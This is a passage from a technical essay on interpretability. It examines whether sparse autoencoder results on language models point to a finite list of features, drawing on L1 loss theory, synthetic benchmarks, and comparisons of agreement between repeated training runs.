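If SAEs kept splitting latents at every width researchers could train, that would not be evidence against a short, fixed list of features, because the L1 loss alone predicts this splitting.

### How far a real SAE is from the end

We can also tell from the loss when a dictionary needs no more latents. Dorrell shows that if a solution is locally optimal and its error is at most λ long on every data point, then adding latents cannot lower the loss. The proof adds unused latents until the dictionary is wide enough for the loss to be convex. The solution is still a local minimum at that width, so by convexity it is a global minimum.

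Dorrell's measurements on GPT-2 Small allow a rough estimate of how far a real SAE is from passing this test. For an SAE with 24,576 latents, he converted the training settings into the form of the loss used here, which gives a λ of about 3% of an activation's distance from the average activation. The SAE leaves 14% of the variance unexplained, so a typical error is about 37% of that distance, or about twelve times λ. To pass, the SAE would have to leave less than 0.1% of the variance unexplained.

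A perfect list of GPT-2's features wouldn't pass either. Such SAEs use about 65 latents per token. If a token had 65 perpendicular features, the shrinkage from the penalty alone would leave an error of λ√65, or about eight times λ. Dorrell's measurements show this shrinkage. At an optimum, the error along each active latent's atom should average λ, and Dorrell measured a typical value of 2.38 with a λ of 2.32.

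We can't infer from the theorem how much of this splitting happens in practice. Anthropic's widest SAE has 34 million latents, too few to give each of the billions of tokens in an SAE training set its own. An ordinary SAE also can't always give a token its own latent, because a ReLU latent can pick out a token only if a flat boundary separates that token from all the others. As in the circle example, the benefit of each further atom soon becomes tiny, so training may never achieve it.

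### The sparse-parity network

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, studied a network whose task limits how many features it could need. The input has 15 numbers. Three indicate which of three tasks applies, and the other twelve are bits, four for each task. The network has to determine whether the four bits for the chosen task contain an odd number of ones. It has one hidden layer of 64 neurons.

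They trained SAEs on the hidden layer with 32 to 1,024 latents, or half to 16 times the number of neurons. For each width they tried L1 penalties of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. Their loss lacks Dorrell's factor of 2, so a penalty of 0.1 in their experiment is a λ of 0.05 in his. They repeated every setting with five random seeds and three SAEs per seed.

They didn't count the latents that fire. They added up each latent's activation over all the samples and divided by the total for all latents, which gives latent i a share pᵢ. The number of effective features is then

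F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The exponent is the Shannon entropy of the shares. Four latents with equal shares give F = 4. If one latent has 70% of the activation and three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. A rarely used latent adds little to F, which cannot exceed the number of latents.

At penalties of 0.1 and above, F levelled off as the SAEs got wider, though the plateau at 10 is uninformative because that penalty suppressed the features entirely. At 0.01, F kept growing across all the widths. Bereska and colleagues take the plateau as a sign that they were measuring the network's own structure, and attribute the growth at 0.01 to feature splitting.

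F doubles if every latent splits into two equal halves, so the plateau is evidence that the wider SAEs weren't splitting all their latents. It is weaker evidence for a finite list of features, for several reasons.

An entropy count can level off even as the list of latents grows without limit. For example, if infinitely many latents have shares in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, F is about 5.1. The gap is smaller in one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model from the research group EleutherAI, where about 21,000 latents fired and the measure gave 5,600 effective features (a caption in the same paper gives about 10,000). The number of rare latents in such a layer could keep growing and hardly change the count.

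The "known answer" is also vague. The task has 15 inputs, 48 combinations of a task with its four relevant bits, and three parities to compute. Any of these might be the list of features the network uses, and Bereska and colleagues don't commit to a number. Because they call a penalty appropriate when it gives a plateau, the plateau can't confirm that the penalty was right without an expected number of features to compare it with.

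The growth at a λ of 0.01 need not be splitting either. In the theory, an SAE gains less from merging or splitting when the penalty is weak. Merging two perpendicular features of strength 1 saves 0.11 at a λ of 0.1, but only 0.012 at a λ of 0.01. But a weak penalty also lets an SAE spread the same content over many overlapping latents, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. Dilution would also make F rise with width, so the count alone can't distinguish it from splitting.

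Two other networks in the same study provide a better check. They reverse or sort short sequences, and the researchers squeezed their activations into fewer and fewer dimensions. The SAE feature count settled at 12 for reversing and 10 for sorting. With fewer dimensions than that, the networks got worse at the task and eventually failed. So the count matched the number of dimensions the network needs, which doesn't depend on an SAE. But these networks showed no superposition, so their features could be counted without an SAE, and the check doesn't cover the harder case of a network with more features than dimensions.

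For that case, Bereska and colleagues used 100 toy networks that each compressed 20 features into five neurons. The measure correlated at 0.94 with reference values computed from the networks' weights. This correlation shows that the measure ranks networks correctly, but it could still be off by a constant factor. They recommend using it to compare networks, not to get absolute counts.

### Coastlines and rulers

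Bereska and colleagues compare the problem to measuring a coastline, which Benoit Mandelbrot discussed in 1967. A shorter ruler follows more of the bays and headlands, so the measured length increases, possibly without bound. Larger dictionaries might similarly find ever more features at finer scales.

Their results fit the coastline comparison better if λ sets the length of the ruler and dictionary width is the number of rulers, whereas they treat a larger dictionary as a finer ruler. With a ruler one kilometre long, any coastline has a definite length, and adding rulers doesn't change it once there are enough to go all the way round. So we should expect a plateau in width at a fixed λ even if the coast has no true length. To find out whether it has one, we have to shorten the ruler by changing λ and see whether the measurements settle, as they do for a round pond.

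The rule that activations within λ of the bias need no atom shows how this works for features. Suppose a network has 1,000 features that occur one at a time, in perpendicular directions, and the i-th has a strength of 1/i. Suppose also that most tokens contain none of them, so the bias sits at zero. A feature gets an atom only if its strength exceeds λ:

| λ | Atoms in the smallest optimal dictionary |
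|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 999 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 |

At every λ, the count stops rising once the SAE is wide enough, but only the last row gives the true number. If the list were infinite, each row would still plateau, but the plateaus would keep getting higher from row to row. If instead all 1,000 features had a strength of 1, the count would be 1,000 at every λ below 1.

A plateau at one chosen λ gives a count at that scale. A true count would produce a plateau at the same height over a wide range of λ. The sparse-parity experiment can't establish that, because its penalties were ten times apart and only two of them gave a usable plateau. At λ = 0.01, the one finer scale tried, the count hadn't levelled off by 1,024 latents. Bereska and colleagues also warn that changing the SAE's configuration shifts all the counts.

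The experiment doesn't contradict the theorem either. The network has only 3 × 2¹², or 12,288, possible inputs, so its hidden layer can take at most 12,288 different values. A dictionary with one atom for each value would be up to twelve times as wide as the widest SAE in the experiment. The plateau occurs at widths far below the limit that the theorem covers.

### Synthetic data with a list we know

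Researchers can avoid the vagueness of the parity task by constructing activations from a list of directions they choose. Until recently, most such tests were small. According to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), they typically used an expansion factor (the number of latents per activation dimension) of about 2, while SAEs for language models use factors of 32 to 256, which make recovery harder.

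The largest standard test, *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), places 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the activation size of GPT-2 Small. Two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which a child can fire only with its parent and siblings never fire together. Some features are correlated, and on average 34 are active on each data point. The feature list is finite by construction, but the data have many of the complications that make language models hard to analyse.

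They recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the true number, because they say SAEs for language models are always narrower than the unknown number of true features. This fairly summarizes what Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, but it also builds one answer to our question into the test. Training only narrow SAEs can't show what an SAE does when it has more latents than there are true features.

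On that side, the SAEs mostly learn the common features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), which uses the same data, assumes that an SAE with 4,096 latents learns roughly the first 4,096 features and leaves out the other 12,288. The score for matching the true directions averages only over the SAE's latents, so missing features don't lower it. Even so, none of the five types of SAE that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried got a perfect score. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best but reconstructed the data poorly. SAEs that use matching pursuit reconstructed the data well, but they did so by fitting the interference between overlapping features, without learning the features themselves. A falling error curve, like those for GPT-4 and Gemma 2, can therefore come partly from latents that match no true feature.

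An SAE can recover the true features quite well when it has the true width. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), a new training method with 16,384 latents reached an average cosine of 0.90 between true features and their matched atoms, with an average of fewer than one dead latent per run over three runs. If a language model had a feature list like this one, and a researcher happened to pick the right width, an SAE could come close to recovering it. But the number of live latents is a poor sign of success, because a matching-pursuit SAE in the same comparison had only two dead latents and recovered the features less well.

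Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested a width above the true number as well. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, some of them in parent-and-child pairs, with between four and eight active at a time. The SAEs were ordinary ones with an L1 penalty. A feature counted as found if it had its own atom with a cosine of at least 0.95. With a λ of 0.001 and half of the pairs nested, doubling the width had these effects, averaged over 20 runs:

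| | 256 latents | 512 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Features found | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| Median cosine between a feature and its nearest atom | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Features with an atom above a cosine of 0.90 | 15 | 34 |
| Share of latents active on a data point | 30% | 23% |
| Runs in which a feature split | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Both SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but the narrower one used 78 active latents on a typical data point that contained only six features. None of the 200 runs across the main experiment's ten settings recovered the complete list, and none produced an atom that merged two features, though the L1 loss rewards merging. Plascencia doubled the training time at one setting and switched to a more common training procedure, and neither helped.

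This matters because the theorem describes the best solution to the L1 loss, and these SAEs didn't reach one. The largest average error in the main experiment corresponds to a length of about 0.11, more than ten times the strongest penalty that Plascencia used, so by Dorrell's test extra latents could still lower the loss. Training instead found a dense, spread-out code that matched few features. The failure may be specific to this data, which packs many active features into only 64 dimensions. Plascencia mentions that and the plain L1 design as possible causes. The benchmark with 16,384 features has many more dimensions.

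The match with the true features also depended on the penalty λ. Of five values tried at the true width, 0.003 gave the best match, with worse matches at both higher and lower values. The 512-latent SAEs matched the true features better than the 256-latent ones on every measure, even though they had twice as many latents as there were features. A researcher who didn't know that there were 256 features would have had no reason to stop at 256 latents.

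## Repeated training runs, and language models retrained to fit a dictionary

Researchers can compare a learned dictionary with the true one on synthetic data, but for a language model they can only compare it with another learned dictionary, usually from an SAE trained on the same activations with different random starting values. If the activations have a true dictionary and training finds it, the two runs should produce the same atoms in a different order.

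Two runs can both learn close approximations of the true atoms without agreeing perfectly. If each run learns an atom with a cosine of 0.95 to the true one, each learned atom is 18.2° off, so the two are at most 36.4° apart and their cosine is at least 0.80. If many pairs had cosines near 0.3, at least one run would have missed the true atom in each of those pairs.

### Forty-two per cent in common

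Paulo and Belrose (2026) ran this check in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using SAEs that keep only the K largest latents on each token. They trained their main pair, with 32,768 latents each, on the output of a block of neurons in EleutherAI's Pythia-160M. Both received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their initial weights differed.

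Latents have no natural order, so comparing two dictionaries requires pairing their latents first. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. Paulo and Belrose ran it twice, once on the atoms and once on the encoder weights. They counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

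By this test, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. A pair trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents each, shared 30%. A blog post by EleutherAI reports 53% for a pair with the same width, layer, training text and threshold as the first pair. Nobody explains the difference, so gaps of ten points between studies may not be meaningful.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35% of one SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the eight other runs. If every latent had the same 42% chance of turning up in any other run, only 1.3% would have had no counterpart. Some latents therefore turn up in nearly every run, while others rarely turn up in a second.

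A long but finite list of features could produce this pattern. Suppose the 11,500 or so unmatched latents came from a pool of a million rare features, and each run found a random 11,500 of them. Only about 9% of the features found in one run would appear in at least one of eight other runs. The firing frequencies partly fit this explanation, because the rarest latents tended to have no counterpart. But many unmatched latents fired more often than latents that every run found, and a pool of rare features can't explain those.

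Some unmatched latents are interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given only a description of this latent, Llama 3.1 70B picked out the texts that activate it with 86.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and fired on short groups of characters inside longer words.

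### Why agreement falls with width

Paulo and Belrose found that repeated training runs agreed less when the SAEs were wider. A finite list of features doesn't obviously predict this. If each run drew its n latents at random from a list of m features, two runs would share a fraction n/m of them on average, so agreement would rise with width. If each run found the n most common features, agreement would be near 100% at every width up to m. It would fall only beyond m, where the surplus latents would have no features left to learn.

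The wider SAEs may simply have been undertrained. All widths got the same 8 billion tokens, but by Gao's rule an SAE four times as wide needs about two and a half times as many. Agreement rose when Paulo and Belrose trained for longer.

Feature manifolds could also make runs disagree, though circles are unlikely to. If two runs each place 16 evenly spaced atoms around a circle, every atom in one run is within 11.25° of an atom in the other, a cosine of at least 0.98. Even with four atoms each, the closest match has a cosine of at least 0.707, just above the threshold. Runs are more likely to disagree on a manifold that has more dimensions and is covered by few atoms. For example, if two SAEs each represent the same 16-dimensional subspace with 16 perpendicular atoms, one set can be rotated so that every atom has a cosine of ±0.25 with every atom in the other set, and the SAEs would share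 no latent despite representing the same feature.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Gerasimov and others which found that latents specific to one run cluster in low-dimensional subspaces that recur across runs. That work also found that these latents contribute little to reconstruction or prediction. The number of subspaces might therefore be stable across runs even though the number of latents isn't.

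### An average of 0.80

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers gave up on agreement between training runs too early. They also use the Hungarian algorithm, but match only on the atoms, and they report the average absolute cosine of all the pairs, without a threshold. On Pythia-160M, that average was 0.80 for SAEs that keep the K largest latents.

The difference in measures explains only part of the gap between an average of 0.80 and a share of 42%. In Paulo and Belrose's main pair, latents with the same partner in both pairings had an average cosine of 0.72, and the others 0.33, so the overall average was below 0.72. Song and colleagues' SAEs agreed more. In one comparison, 83% of their pairs had a cosine above 0.58.

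Their SAEs had half as many latents, which should raise agreement according to Paulo and Belrose's own results. They also trained on the residual stream at a different layer. Most importantly, they tried several settings for each type of SAE and kept the one with the highest agreement across three runs. This is a fair way to measure how much agreement is possible, but the score overstates what a researcher would get from settings chosen for another purpose.

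The two studies also disagree about which SAEs are most stable. Song and colleagues got the highest scores from SAEs that keep the K largest latents, whereas Paulo and Belrose found more agreement among SAEs with an L1 penalty, at least on GPT-2. Song and colleagues' standard L1 SAEs had many latents that rarely fired, which lowered the average. Rare latents generally agree less. In the SAEs that keep the K largest, latents firing about once or twice per million tokens or less had an average cosine of 0.51, against 0.96 for the most common ones.

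Song and colleagues prove that two such SAEs must learn the same dictionary if they reconstruct the data exactly, always distinguish different sparse combinations, and are trained on enough data. With 16 latents and three active, the theorem uses 3 × 560², or 940,800, examples. With 16,384 latents and 20 active, the number has more than 130 digits. But the theorem gives only a sufficient condition. In practice, 50,000 examples were enough for SAEs with 16 latents to reach a cosine similarity of 0.97 with a true dictionary of 16 features.

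Their other synthetic tests show how agreement depends on width when the true list is finite:

| True features | Latents | Average cosine with the true dictionary | Average cosine between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With more latents than true features, each run finds the true features but fills its spare latents differently. With fewer, each run learns a different subset or mixture of the true features. Agreement between runs should therefore peak when the number of latents is close to the number of true features, which gives a test for a finite list that doesn't require knowing the list.

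The peak in agreement is less clear when some features are more common than others. When Song and colleagues varied the frequency of groups of features, the number of latents a group received grew roughly as its frequency to the power 1.4, so a group twice as common got about 2.6 times as many latents. One SAE can then have too many latents for common features and too few for rare ones, and no single width is right for both. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell as width grew, without a peak, but this doesn't rule out a finite list of features, because feature frequencies in language are so uneven.

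### Three obstacles to an identifiable SAE

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, define agreement more strictly. They call an SAE design nearly identifiable if two independent runs on unlimited data give nearly the same atoms and, on almost every input, nearly the same latent activations, ignoring differences in the atoms' order or sign. Their definition doesn't refer to a true dictionary, so researchers can test it on any model.

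The condition on latent activations matters because two SAEs can share a dictionary without meeting it. For example, if a dictionary has two perpendicular atoms and two more that lie between them in the same plane, any point in the plane is a weighted sum of either pair, provided coefficients can be negative. Two SAEs with these same atoms can then activate different latents and reconstruct every input equally well.

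Nelson and colleagues name three obstacles and change the SAE to address each one:

- Ordinary latents can't be negative, so a property with high and low values takes two opposite atoms. The changed SAE keeps the K activations with the largest size and lets them be negative.
- Atoms that are used together may overlap too much for the coefficients to be unique. A penalty in training pushes such atoms towards being perpendicular, but only for combinations that the encoder finds likely on real inputs.
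- An encoder with one matrix multiplication may be too simple to find the right coefficients. The changed encoder refines its answer in five steps.

They prove that two SAEs must nearly agree if both reconstruct well, their atoms pass the overlap condition, and features occur in varied enough combinations. While formalising the proof for a computer to check, they found that their original assumption about the variety of combinations was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

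On noiseless synthetic data with 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the average cosine between matched atoms from two runs was 0.61 for the ordinary SAE and 0.999 with all three changes. When the true atoms came in clusters, the three changes raised it from 0.63 to 0.93. The results were quite different on layer 12 of Pythia-160M, with the same number of latents and 40 active. The table converts the paper's measure of overlap between active latents into an approximate count.

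| SAE | Reconstruction error | Average cosine between runs | Active latents in common, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.166 | 0.81 | 23 |
| Negative activations allowed | 0.177 | 0.87 | 31 |
| With the overlap penalty as well | 0.179 | 0.86 | 28 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 0.148 | 0.80 | 22 |

Allowing negative activations helped, but the full set of changes gave the lowest error and the least agreement. Nelson and colleagues think the remaining obstacle is mainly optimisation, with training getting stuck in different poor solutions. They also say 4,096 latents may be too few.

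If Pythia's activations were sums of atoms from a list of about 4,096, like the synthetic data, two runs of the same training method should both have come close to finding that list. They didn't, which counts against a list of that length. We can conclude little about longer lists, because two runs of an SAE that is too narrow can learn different features even when a true dictionary exists. The theorem doesn't settle the question either, because its guarantee tightens as the error approaches zero, and the error on Pythia was about 150 times the error on the synthetic data.

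### Poor training and stable answers

Disagreement between runs can thus come from the optimiser, and longer training often reduces it. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with between 5 million and 500 million tokens and matched the latents of the smaller runs to those of the largest. Under a strict test, 2% of the latents matched after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to that of the largest run at 5 million tokens, so reconstruction error alone would not have shown that the latents were still changing.

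Their theorem on when runs converge has good optimisation and a unique best dictionary as separate conditions, so a measured disagreement between runs doesn't show which condition failed.

Agreement between training runs shows only that the training objective has a stable answer, not that the network uses the features they find. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, gives the same directions on every run over the same data, whether or not the network uses them. Two SAEs could likewise agree perfectly on an incorrect dictionary if both learned the same merged latents for Smith's coloured shapes.

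SAEs can also agree because they started from the same values. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, so similar latents in different SAEs from that set are weaker evidence than they seem.

Agreement between training runs can be more informative when the runs differ in more than the seed. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) varied the dictionary width and the training text, using two embedding models. They assume that every vector is an exact sum of at most K atoms from a list of M. They prove that if every combination of K atoms occurs, any dictionary with fewer than M atoms that still reproduces every vector must sometimes use at least 2K atoms at once.

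They also prove that SAEs with fewer latents than the list has features should approximately recover its most common features, provided the features don't always occur together and the SAE's sparsity is set correctly. Common features should then appear at every width and in different kinds of text. In their experiments, about 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,000 latents had matches in all five wider SAEs, the largest of which had 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different text collections shared between 26% and 59% of their features. With principal component analysis, at most 15% of the components were shared, and usually none were.

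The tests also covered hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. At every level, recovery was best at one of the two largest widths. Some parent features that vanished at middle widths came back in wider SAEs, whereas under ordinary splitting and absorption they would be expected to stay lost.

These results are more consistent with Paulo and Belrose's than they first appear. A narrow SAE contains mostly common features, which reappear elsewhere, and the disagreement is among the additional latents of wide SAEs. Peng and colleagues provide good evidence for a stable set of common features, at least in embedding models. This doesn't show that the full list of features is finite, because an infinite set of increasingly rare features could have equally stable common members.

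### A core of 197 latents

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* found a core of 197 latents in Gemma 2 2B that looks like another set of recurring features. The core makes up just 0.3% of the dictionary, partly because each round kept only the fewest latents that together accounted for 90% of the smallest nested group's estimated effect on Gemma's predictions. A genuine feature could therefore be left out because it rarely had much effect on the predictions.

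The researchers then froze the core's encoder directions and trained new SAEs at several sparsity levels. Several benchmark scores improved, which shows that the directions remain useful when the SAE is allowed more or fewer latents per token. But the researchers supplied those directions. If a true dictionary existed, we would expect runs with different seeds to find the same 197 on their own.

### Fitting the language model to the dictionary

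Researchers can also turn the problem around by choosing a dictionary and training the language model to use it. Barez and colleagues list feature-sparse training among the methods for making a model interpretable by design. In its simplest form, fitting a model to a fixed dictionary A would mean fine-tuning it to lower

prediction loss + β‖x − Az‖²

where z has at most k non-zero entries and β sets how strictly the activations must follow the dictionary. If the second term becomes close to zero on new text, the activations really are sparse sums. The researcher knows the number of atoms and can choose them to be nearly perpendicular, as the recovery theorems require.

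Such a model would be a useful control for the experiments above. Its dictionary would be known, but its activations, unlike synthetic data, would come from a working network processing real text. If two SAEs trained on it differed as much as two SAEs trained on Pythia, the cause would be SAE training or a mismatch in width or sparsity.

The quantity to measure is how much worse the fine-tuned model predicts text. This differs from the loss from inserting an SAE's reconstruction into an unchanged model, as Gao and colleagues did with GPT-4, because fine-tuning lets the other layers adapt to the new activations. A small drop in prediction quality would show that a network can predict text well with a finite dictionary, but not that the original network had one.

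Two networks can make identical predictions from different activations. Suppose a network's next step multiplies the activation x by a matrix W. For any invertible matrix M, replacing x with Mx and W with WM⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, but it can turn perpendicular atoms into strongly overlapping ones. So we can't tell from an ordinary model's good predictions whether its atoms are nearly perpendicular.

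It would be more informative to take a dictionary learned from the original model and measure how far fine-tuning moves the activations. If the activations were already close to sparse sums of the dictionary's atoms, they should hardly move. If they move a long way, the finite dictionary describes the fine-tuned model and may have little to do with the original.
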